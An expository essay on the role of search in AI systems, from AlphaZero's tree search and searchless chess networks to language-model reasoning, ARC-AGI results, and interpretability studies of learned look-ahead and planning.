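$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

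Here $Q(a)$ is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move $a$, $P(a)$ is the move's probability under the policy, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The left term favours moves that have turned out well so far, while the right term favours moves with high probability under the policy that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose there are only two moves, A and B, and $c$ is 1. The policy gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%. So far the search has tried A 90 times, with an average winning chance of 50%, and B 10 times, with an average of 52%. A's total is $0.50 + 0.9 \times 10/91 \approx 0.60$ and B's is $0.52 + 0.1 \times 10/11 \approx 0.61$, so the search tries B next, although the network initially gave A a much higher probability.

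When the program reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, it adds the position and runs the network on it once. The policy output guides later visits. The program uses the value output to update the average value of every move that led there, counting what is good for one player as bad for the other. After 1,600 rounds, which take about 0.4 seconds, it chooses a move according to how often it tried each one.

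The search also supplies the training data. The program plays games against itself, and after each game the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty for large weights. The left part compares the predicted value $v$ with the actual result $z$. The right part compares the policy $p$ with $\pi$, the share of its tries that the search spent on each move. If the policy gave B 10% and the search spent 60% of its tries on B, training pushes the policy towards 60%. The next search then starts from better suggestions. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) adds that this works only if the search is thorough enough to overturn some of the network's preferences, because otherwise the network has little to learn from it.

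The system did not have to learn any of this procedure. *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* points out that DeepMind's engineers programmed the tree search themselves in AlphaZero, a later version that plays several games.

### Playing strength with and without search

Silver and colleagues measured strength in Elo points, the rating scale used in competitive chess. A player with a 200-point lead should win about 75% of games. The fully trained program was rated 5,185 with five seconds per move. The network alone, which played the move it assigned the highest probability, was rated 3,055. Taken literally, this gap means the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the complete program.

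The network alone was still a strong player, rated only slightly below AlphaGo Fan, the version that used search to beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. DeepMind had earlier tested the original AlphaGo's policy network, without search, against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move but used much less knowledge of Go. The network won 85% of the games.

Better networks also made AlphaGo much stronger with the same search. A more modern arrangement of layers added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600.

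AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as the leading conventional program, Stockfish, and still beat it over 1,000 games. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared AlphaZero and a similar open-source program, Leela Chess Zero, with and without search:

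| Player | AlphaZero | Leela Chess Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Policy only | 1,777 | 2,292 |
| Value only | 1,992 | 2,418 |
| 400 rounds of tree search per move | 2,470 | 2,858 |

The value-only players still look one move ahead, evaluating the position after each legal move and picking the best. A full tree search adds another 440 to 480 points. Leela's policy without search comes within 180 points of AlphaZero with search, so a better network can make up for most of the missing search.

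These figures understate what search contributed. Every network in the table learned from games played with the help of search, and it keeps what it learned when the search is removed.

### Exchanging training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much extra training it takes to replace search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards of different sizes, saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages, and had the versions play each other. On a 9-by-9 board, a player trained with ten times as much computation needed about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. This held until the search consisted of a single position.

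Whether extra training is worth the reduction in search depends on how much people use the network. Suppose the original training took as much compute as the search for a million moves. Increasing training tenfold then takes additional compute equal to the original search for nine million moves, and it cuts the search on each move by 14/15. The savings equal the additional compute after about 9.6 million moves.

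Jones was surprised that training could replace search so easily, since search seemed to need much less computation. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all the positions that might arise. More computation of either kind can make a player stronger. A player trained with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two thirds of their games. The win rate would be the same if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number won.

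These networks played a simple game on small boards, where the best ones were nearly perfect, so the exact ratio may not apply elsewhere. Training also included a 64-position search for every move, so the experiment compares more search in advance with more search during the game.

### Chess networks that play without search

Ruoss and colleagues trained a network that plays chess without searching. They took positions from 10 million human games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the winning chances after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the estimates from the position and the move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction.

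Ruoss and colleagues' searchless chess network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which they call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) call it "master" level in *Beyond Search-Imitation*. The same network scored only 2,299 in a tournament against other engines, and nobody has tested such networks in slow games, where people play better. It did not reach these ratings by memorising positions, because most positions in a new game are not in the training data.

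The network's training data took Stockfish about 24 years of processor time to produce, and almost every number in it came from a search. The network learned to predict what the search would find, which is a form of amortised inference. The experiment shows that a network can store the results of billions of searches in a form that works on new positions, but not that a system could have acquired this knowledge without search.

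The network also stayed about 400 points below its teacher. Part of its weakness was in finishing games it was winning. If several moves all lead to a certain win, their predicted values are nearly identical, and the program may switch between winning plans without completing any. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose the move when the top five moves all seemed certain to win, so the program still relied on a little search.

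Newer networks of this kind are stronger, but they learned from search too. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained one on games in which its teacher, Leela Chess Zero, examined 600 positions per move. Its policy alone reached 2,374 points in an engine tournament, slightly more than the network by Ruoss and colleagues, with less than a fiftieth of the computation. In early tests, the kind of network that guided the teacher's search made almost no difference, so the researchers suspect that only the strength of the teacher's play matters. When they used the new network in Leela's search, it played over 100 points better than an older network of about the same size. So even a network that plays well alone benefits from search.

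Miłosz and colleagues trained this kind of network further by having it play itself without search. Its accuracy on 100,000 chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength hardly changed. The extra training mostly brought out what the network had already learned from search. In almost all the newly solved puzzles, the original network had ranked the right move second or third, and the further training taught it none of the solutions to which it had originally given less than about a 5% probability.

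Some games, however, can be learned with little or no search. The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned to play well while looking only a move or two ahead. *Reasoning is not search*, a forum post, argues that the systems that played the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 without search were not convincingly superhuman. This slightly understates the strength of the Dota 2 system, which beat the reigning world champions in 2019, though under simplified rules.

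### Tasks without an exact simulator

AlphaGo Zero learned almost everything it knew about Go, but its programmers gave it the rules, which determine exactly which position each move leads to and who has won at the end. Such rules are rarely available elsewhere. A program that plans a business negotiation has to guess how the other side will respond, and people may disagree for years about whether the outcome was good.

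Small errors in such guesses add up over a long plan, just as a guide's mistakes do over a long sequence of chess moves. Unreliable scores cause a different problem, because searching for high scores tends to turn up options that are overrated. Suppose a program compares 1,000 equally good plans, using estimates with a typical error of 10 points. The plan with the best estimate will on average be about 32 points worse than it seems, and this gap grows as the program compares more plans.

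*Tree of Thoughts* (2023) used a language model both to propose steps and to score them. One test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, for instance, one can calculate 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, and then 4 × 6 = 24. The model suggested next calculations and rated the chance of reaching 24 from each result as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". An ordinary search program kept the most promising results and prompted the model to continue from them.

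According to *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023), GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, solved 4% of the test problems when it wrote out its reasoning once. With the tree search, it solved 74%. For each problem, the search visited about 70 intermediate results and called the model four times per result, or about 280 times in total, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023).

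This was a large improvement, but the Game of 24 is unusually easy to search. A solution takes only three calculations, and a short program can check all of the possible sequences, at most 3,888, in a fraction of a second. The model can also often tell when the remaining numbers are too small or too large to reach 24. The method also improved results on small crosswords and on a creative writing task, though the creative writing score was much less objective.

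The Chinese company DeepSeek tried tree search on a larger scale while developing its reasoning model R1. It hoped to repeat AlphaGo Zero's cycle, in which search produces better answers and training on those answers improves the search. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this failed for two reasons. First, text allows exponentially more continuations than chess does. DeepSeek limited the number of continuations at each point, but the model then often got stuck on an answer that was better only than similar ones. Second, the search needed a value model to judge unfinished reasoning, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one accurate enough for the cycle to work.

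DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method. It had the model write 16 complete answers to each question, used fixed rules to check whether the final answers were right, and trained the model to make the correct ones more likely. This raised the score of R1-Zero, a preliminary version, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students. During training, the model's answers got longer, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternative approaches, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

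DeepSeek's failure doesn't rule out tree search with language models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) notes that the company says only that the attempt came early in the project. *DeepSearch* (2025) later used tree search to train a small model on mathematics problems with known answers. Each branch added 256 tokens (words or parts of words) at once to reduce the number of decisions, so an answer of 16,384 tokens had at most 64 branching points. Longer pieces gave the search fewer chances to branch and made it less likely to find a solution. The search could also check complete attempts against the known answers, so it depended less on guesses about unfinished ones.

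### Finding a right answer and recognising it

The simplest way to search with a language model is to ask it the same question many times. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of being right, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is right is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99.99% after 1,000. But someone still has to find the right answer among the wrong ones.

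*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured how often a small model, Llama 3 8B, produced a correct answer to mathematics problems, and how often that answer could be picked out from its other attempts. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 attempts this rose to 98.44%. The researchers then selected a single answer for each problem, either by taking the most common one or by using a second model to score the attempts. For the method that gained most from the extra attempts, accuracy rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

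Voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes more often than it gets the answer right. If 30% of the attempts are right and 40% share the same error, more attempts only make the wrong answer more certain to win. Scoring the attempts has a limit too. Suppose a checker accepts right answers with probability $t$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, and the program returns the first answer that the checker accepts. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this answer is right is

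$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

Making more attempts doesn't change the expected accuracy of the answers a checker accepts. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. If a model is right 20% of the time, about 83% of its accepted answers will be right. If it is right 1% of the time, only about 17% will be, even with a million attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studies this problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends remeasuring a checker's error rates whenever the model changes, and warns against assuming that the majority vote of several judges will eventually be right.

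*DeepSeek-R1* shows how much the same technique depends on the model. On the AIME, taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, from 9.3% to 13.4%. Voting raised R1's score from 79.8% to 86.7%. At least one of R1's 64 attempts was right for 90% of the problems, so voting achieved about two thirds of the improvement possible from choosing among them.

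### Problems with an automatic checker

In formal mathematics, a computer can reliably check whether an answer is right. The Lean program, for example, checks every step of a proof written as code in the Lean language. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used a search similar to AlphaZero's to build such proofs, and trained on about 80 million formal problems. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems. Together with a geometry program that solved a fourth, it scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

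AlphaProof relied on search more than a contestant could. People first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants had nine hours in total. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variations and trained on them before trying again, so it was also learning during the contest. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit and didn't use a formal checker. Google's model explored several lines of reasoning in parallel, so it still used some search.

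AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better computer programs. Language models propose changes to a program, and an automatic test runs and scores each new version. The system keeps the best versions and includes some of them in the prompts for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the general method that had been the best since 1969. It also found a better way to distribute work in Google's data centres, which recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

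AlphaEvolve did worse when its developers removed its ability to build on earlier successes, which shows that the search contributed something. It also did worse when only a small language model proposed the changes, so even with an exact score, it still needed a knowledgeable model to propose them. The method can't be used for most problems, because people have to write the test and a program can only optimise what the test measures.

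### Search on ARC-AGI puzzles

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to measure the ability to learn from few examples. Each puzzle has a few example pairs of small coloured grids, each an input and its output, and the solver must infer the rule that links them and apply it to a new input. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape, or to extend a line until it hits a wall. A program that fails to reproduce the example pairs must be wrong, but the pairs are an imperfect checker because a program that reproduces them may still get the new grid wrong.

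In 2020, Johan Sonny Wind won the first competition with a program that tried combinations of 142 grid transformations, such as rotating the grid or cutting out an object. He had written the transformations by hand after studying many puzzles. There are about 2.9 million sequences of three transformations and about 400 million sequences of four, so the program could only find short solutions. It solved about 20% of the hidden test puzzles.

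Language models can guide such a search. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle. His system kept the programs that reproduced the examples and had the model fix some that came close. GPT-4o solved less than a tenth of the puzzles when it answered directly, but this method solved 50% of a public test set. Greenblatt estimated that doubling the number of programs added about three percentage points to the score. At that rate, going from 50% to 85% would take around 3,000 times as many programs.

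Six months later, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on a different test set. It scored 87.5% when it made 1,024 attempts per puzzle instead of six, which took 172 times as much computation. The extra search helped, but most of the progress since GPT-4o came from the better model.

A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. Its designers chose puzzles that are hard to solve with simple combinations of transformations, and Wind's program solved fewer than 2% of them. In February 2026 Johan Land, an independent developer, reached 72.9% with a system built around OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which alone scored a little over 50%. Land's system called language models many times in different ways, both to reason about the grids and to write programs, and used further calls to choose among the answers. This cost about $39 per puzzle.

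| System | How it searches | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind's program (2020) | Tries combinations of hand-written transformations | about 20% | under 2% |
| Greenblatt's system (2024) | Tests about 8,000 programs from GPT-4o | 50% | not tested |
| Land's system (February 2026) | Combines and judges many model answers | 94.5% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | No added search | 98% | 77.1% |

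The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little. But later in the same month, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Land's system on both versions without any added search, for about one dollar per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2. The model does reason at length before it answers, and may consider several possible rules. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google system that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, scored still higher that month, with 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Added search often gave a system an early lead, but better-trained models repeatedly caught up at a lower cost and then became better starting points for further search.

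### What makes search effective

In all these examples, search worked only as well as the parts that guided it. A system needs a way to propose promising options, a way to evaluate them, and a model that predicts their consequences. A weakness in any one of these can limit the search even when the others are excellent.

If the proposer almost never suggests the right option, search will rarely find it, even with a perfect evaluator. AlphaGo Zero reduces this risk by eventually trying unlikely moves, which is practical when there are 250 options but not when the options are all possible paragraphs.

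Search can fail even in Go if the evaluator is weak. In 2022, researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program that works much like AlphaGo Zero. Their program let KataGo surround some of its stones, then encircled the surrounding group. KataGo's network usually rated this ring-shaped group as safe until it was too late to save it. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of the games when it examined ten million positions per move. An amateur player learned the strategy and beat a similar program in 14 out of 15 games. KataGo had an exact simulator of Go, but its search relied on values that were wrong in this kind of position.

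DeepMind's MuZero searches with an imperfect model, since it learns to predict the consequences of its moves from experience instead of being given them. In Go, it played at least as well as AlphaZero and continued to improve with more thinking time. On Atari games, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations per move. Its developers suggested that this was because the learned model was less accurate there than in Go. MuZero also did well on Atari when it chose moves directly from its policy, without searching, presumably because the policy had already learned much of what search could add.

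A learning system can acquire all three parts from experience, and search can help it do so. This is good evidence that search is useful to a system with a lot of knowledge. But it counts against the stronger claim that search is enough, because the same search procedure can be superhuman or nearly useless depending on what guides it.

People may narrow down their options differently. *Reasoning is not search* describes a chess game in which the writer needed to move a rook without allowing a particular defence. Only three rook moves prevented it, and working out what each move had to achieve left very few sequences to consider. A commenter replied that alpha-beta pruning also needs little search if it examines good moves first. The writer answered that programmers give such programs their shortcuts in advance, while people find new ones to suit the problem and can take the clock or their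 opponent's habits into account.

A player's later analysis of a single game is weak evidence about how people think, and a trained network also recognises features that nobody programmed. But the objection is right that neither tree search nor alpha-beta pruning provides a way to work out useful constraints for an unfamiliar problem. If people have a general procedure for this, it would be a better candidate for the compact core than tree search.

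## Do trained networks learn to search?

In *What's General-Purpose Search*, an essay on an AI safety forum, John Wentworth (2022) describes a kind of search that works out useful constraints for itself. He argues that training is likely to produce this search inside a network without anyone programming it. Researchers have since found planning inside several trained networks, but each network they examined closely planned for only a narrow kind of goal.

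### Planning with constraints and subproblems

Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It doesn't have to solve every problem, which would be intractable. It is also only one part of general intelligence, because gathering information, building models and carrying out plans are separate abilities. Wentworth thinks many people conclude that training won't produce search because they picture it as listing complete plans and discarding the bad ones, which is inefficient.

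His example of a better method is planning a trip to the grocery store. Suppose a week has 60 half-hour slots, the city has 12 stores, and there are 5 sensible routes to each store, which makes 3,600 complete plans. A person starts with the calendar, because time is the tightest constraint, and finds three free slots. Only one is just before going home, so the person picks that one to keep frozen food from melting. The person can choose the store at that point, since there is usually one nearby. This takes 80 checks (60 slots, 3 free slots, 12 stores and 5 routes) instead of 3,600, because making one choice at a time adds the numbers of options instead of multiplying them.

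The same approach works for finding a route. Suppose a courier must cross a city divided by a river with one bridge. The trip passes 20 junctions with three choices at each, so there are $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of turns. The courier first ignores the streets and considers only the river. In this simpler problem, the bridge is the only way across, so the full route must use it too. If the bridge is halfway, the trip splits into two problems of ten junctions, each with 59,049 sequences, or about 118,000 in total. The same search can solve both, first with the bridge as its goal and then as its starting point.

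Problem relaxation means ignoring some constraints, solving the easier problem, and using its solution to guide the search for a full solution. The straight-line distance to Bucharest is another example, since it is the length of the best route for a car that can drive anywhere. People supplied that estimate to the route planner, but Wentworth argues that a general method could produce such heuristics from the problem's own constraints. He also observes that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the exact goal. "Head for the bridge" helps with every address across the river, so a system that finds this heuristic can reuse it for many deliveries.

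A commenter, Leon Lang, objected that "relax the problem" isn't a clear instruction, because it presupposes a description of the problem in which the constraints can be separated. A courier who ignored the river but still accounted for the traffic lights would have gained nothing. So even if relaxation is a general method, it needs a world model that represents rivers and bridges separately from streets.

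### Reasons to expect learned search

Wentworth's main argument is that training favours compact solutions. The fewer weights a solution relies on, the more settings of the network implement it, because the other weights are free to vary. As a toy model, suppose that each weight a solution relies on must fall within a particular tenth of its range, while the other weights can have any value. A solution that relies on 100 weights then takes up $10^{-100}$ of all settings, and one that relies on 200 takes up $10^{-200}$. Training would be far more likely to find the 100-weight solution. If a network has to handle many problems, one general search may need fewer weights than a separate solution for each.

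Subproblems strengthen this argument, because even a system with a single final goal may benefit from a search that accepts any goal and so can also work on subproblems. For example, a system planning a route to a customer may first need to find a way to a bridge, and a search that works only for the built-in goal of reaching the customer can't help with that.

Ruthenis added in a comment that the world selects for general search. Agents often face situations for which they could not have memorised a response, and if failure is fatal, only those that can work one out survive. He said that developers put similar pressure on networks when they avoid repeating training examples. Wentworth agreed that this point was important and missing from his essay. The pressure is weaker when new examples contain familiar patterns, as new chess positions often do.

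### Vendrov's objection

Ivan Vendrov had argued for the opposite conclusion in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). In his view, the compactness argument wrongly assumes that short programs are the ones that gradient descent, the usual method of training a network, is likely to find. The shortest program for sorting a list may be one that shuffles it at random until it happens to be in order, but this is impractical because sorting ten items takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

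A network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer. Vendrov imagines a network that runs 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. If it compared 1,000 options, it could use only five million operations for each. It might do better to use all its computation for good heuristics that produce an answer directly.

*Searching for Search* adds a reason that applies to transformers. While a transformer computes a single output, information passes through each layer only once. If a search needs to evaluate options at three stages, the network has to learn the evaluation three times, in three sets of layers. The search then loses much of the compactness that was supposed to make networks likely to learn it.

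Vendrov and Wentworth also meant different things by "search". Vendrov meant evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. He considered human planning not very search-like because people may directly consider only a few dozen possibilities. Wentworth's definition covers such planning if it works for a wide range of goals. Their disagreement was therefore partly about the definition of search and partly about what training selects for.

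In his original post, Vendrov conceded that networks might learn to search in domains with few shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes. After reading Wentworth's essay, he called the existence of general methods for producing heuristics a strong argument for learned search, and said the essay had made him think it substantially more likely. He accepted the argument from subproblems only for recurrent networks, which can run the same weights repeatedly.

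He still rejected the compactness argument. He thought training favours small weights, which is not the same as favouring a short description. He asked why, if GPT-3's 175 billion weights implemented something compact, people could shrink such models only by about half before performance fell sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that half would already be a lot, and that the freedom might lie in combinations of weights, so people couldn't remove it by deleting individual ones. Models less than a tenth of GPT-3's size have since outperformed it, but they trained on far more text, so they don't show how compressible GPT-3 was.

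A commenter on Vendrov's post took an intermediate view, expecting networks to learn a great many heuristics and an efficient search that uses them. Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree. A network that combines the two might recognise most good moves without looking ahead, and search only in certain kinds of position.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the policy network of Leela Chess Zero without its tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates every list at each layer, so researchers can see which squares matter at each layer.

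"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a smaller, weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move looks like a blunder unless the player foresees the rook move. If Leela looks ahead, its activations should represent the rook's move to h4 before the knight has moved.

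To test this, the researchers altered each position slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece. They chose alterations that changed Leela's answer a lot but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they used a technique called activation patching: they ran Leela on the original position but, at one layer, replaced the numbers for a single square with those from the altered position. If the replacement makes the right move much less likely, that square held information Leela needed.

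At layer 10, replacing the numbers for the third move's destination square (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to lowering the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. For each puzzle, the researchers also found which replacement had the largest effect among the 61 squares that were neither altered nor the destination of the first or third move. That effect was equivalent to lowering the probability from 50% to about 37%.

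They also found an attention head, a part of a transformer that passes information between positions, that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting this one connection to zero, a single number among about 1.5 million like it, lowered the right move's odds by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18%. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple program that tries to read a piece of information from a network's internal numbers. It identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy on Leela, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights.

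This is good evidence that Leela uses information about future moves, and the interventions rule out a mere correlation. But Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not show that Leela compares alternatives. They also chose puzzles in which look-ahead was likely to matter, so their results are of little use for estimating how often Leela needs it in ordinary positions.

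Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, went further in both respects. The effects extended to the fifth move and, weakly, to the seventh (the player's fourth, since the count includes the opponent's moves). Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines of play. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if the network weighs the two lines against each other.

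The same attention head seemed to link moves 1 and 3, 3 and 5, and 5 and 7, so the mechanism is somewhat general. But the head mattered a lot in some arrangements of moves and hardly at all in others, and it mattered more when checkmate was near. Cruz acknowledges that this could be sophisticated pattern matching instead of true planning.

Vendrov expected a policy network like this one not to search, but he was unsure, because its training rewards it for imitating the results of a search. The experiments are some evidence against that expectation, but weaker evidence that search would emerge in a network trained without search results to imitate.

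### When heuristics override look-ahead

A network can also look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to its internal state after every layer to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. Early layers favoured simple ideas such as capturing a piece, and later ones favoured checks and more subtle moves. In 8,648 puzzles, at least one intermediate layer chose the right move but the final output was wrong. Leela solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same selection criteria.

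The look-ahead still worked in these "forgotten" puzzles. Disrupting the third move's square had a large effect, as it did in the solved puzzles, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy. Leela got these puzzles wrong because its last layers favoured safe moves. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the right line involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced the right move with a quiet one.

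The researchers then adjusted the network's state near the end so that the opponent's threats counted for less, and Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 more but fail 129 it had previously solved, so caution sometimes helps. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that produces Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93% of its weight on the right move, so the targets didn't favor these mistakes.

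This fits the intermediate position. Look-ahead is one of several influences on Leela's move, and heuristics that work well in ordinary games can outweigh it. So finding search in a network would not by itself show that the search determines what the network does.

### Planning in Sokoban

The puzzle game Sokoban shows more clearly how a learned plan develops. The player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small warehouse but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In 2019 a DeepMind team trained recurrent networks to play it using only reward, without a built-in planner or simulator. The best network solved more levels when it could process the first image several times before moving.

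In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network of this kind with 1.29 million weights. Their probes predicted a box's direction of movement up to 50 steps in advance with over 90% accuracy. When they edited the network's state to change the predicted direction, the network's action changed accordingly in 49% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they left out pushes that would obviously get a box stuck and counted a case as a success if any alternative direction worked.

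The network also learned to walk in circles, especially at the start of a level. Its plan changed about 60% faster during these loops than at other times. The researchers concluded that the network had learned to delay irreversible pushes until its plan had improved.

They distinguished between having a plan and searching, which they defined as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They found no sign that the network stores a value for each plan, and the benefit of extra thinking time was unrelated to how many positions a standard search program had to examine. They therefore suggested, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) edited plans in a similar network on specially designed levels and thought its planning resembled a search from both ends.

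*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, explains much of the mechanism. The network's state consists of 96 grids, each with one number per square of the warehouse. In many of them, a high number on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction, such as right. The plan is therefore visible as a trail of high numbers.

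The network starts trails at the boxes and the targets, and its weights extend each trail about one square at a time until the trails meet. If a trail runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another trail can take its place. When trails conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The researchers tested this account by erasing what some of the grids had stored from earlier steps.

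| Grids erased | Drop in share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 that store paths | 57.6% |
| A random 37 of those 59 | 41.3% |
| The other 37 | 10.5% |

The researchers also multiplied the weights that extend the trails by 1.4. With this change, the network solved a 40-by-40-square level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels. This makes it unlikely that the network was just relying on memorised positions.

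Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. The network develops competing pieces of a plan and discards some of them, but there is no evidence that it scores complete plans. Sokoban also fits the kind of case where Vendrov allowed that search might emerge, because its levels vary and offer few shortcuts. The network is also recurrent, so it can reuse the same weights to extend a trail repeatedly.

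### Rhymes and arithmetic in language models

Language models learn from text on almost every subject, so a general planner would seem more useful to them than to a chess network. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal state contained signals for "rabbit" and "habit", and the finished line ended in "rabbit".

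When the researchers suppressed the signal for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a signal for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green". In a test on 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. So the model picks the last word of a line first and then finds words that lead up to it. But the plan covers only one line, and the candidates for the last word are simply words that rhyme.

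Language models appear to do arithmetic using heuristics. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) studied how several models do simple sums without writing out any steps. They found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number in a certain range or an answer with a certain remainder. Each neuron makes some answers more likely, and the right answer usually gets the most support. Switching off the neurons relevant to a particular problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off others.

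Anthropic's researchers found something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated that the sum was about 92, in a range from 88 to 97. Another computed that the sum ends in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The only number in that range ending in 5 is 95, so the two results together give the exact answer. One could easily mistake this combination of heuristics for the method taught in school.

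Transformers can still learn algorithms. Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trained a small one to find paths through tree-shaped diagrams, and it learned to work backwards from the goal, one step per layer. That network had only one task, which had a simple general solution. A language model has to predict every kind of text, and sums are a small part of it, so it may reduce its errors sooner by learning approximate rules than by learning a general procedure.

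Anthropic's methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. A more general planner could exist in parts of the network nobody has understood yet, but the known examples are not evidence for one.

### Search in written reasoning

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 write a chain of thought before answering, and it often contains what looks like search. Suppose a model has to make 60 from the numbers 3, 7, 8 and 25. It might first compute 7 × 8 = 56, write that 3 and 25 can't make the missing 4, and abandon the attempt. Then it might compute 3 × 25 = 75, write that it must subtract 15, and get 15 from 7 + 8. Abandoning the first attempt is backtracking. Making 15 from the remaining numbers is a subgoal, which is a smaller puzzle of the same type, as in Wentworth's account of search.

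Written reasoning avoids several of the obstacles to search inside a transformer. A 50-layer network can perform only about 50 steps in sequence before it produces a token. But each token becomes part of the next input, so 10,000 tokens allow up to 500,000 steps. The model can also use the same weights to judge its first idea and its twentieth, so it needs to learn the evaluation only once. The text in effect makes the transformer recurrent, which was Vendrov's condition for accepting the argument from subproblems.

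There is experimental evidence that habits such as checking work and backtracking help models improve with training. In 2025 Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues trained two small models of about the same size, one from Alibaba's Qwen series and one from Meta's Llama series, on number puzzles, rewarding correct answers. The Qwen model, which already tended to check its work and backtrack, improved far more. The Llama model also improved substantially when the researchers first trained it on examples of these habits. Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as those with correct ones, as long as they showed the same habits.

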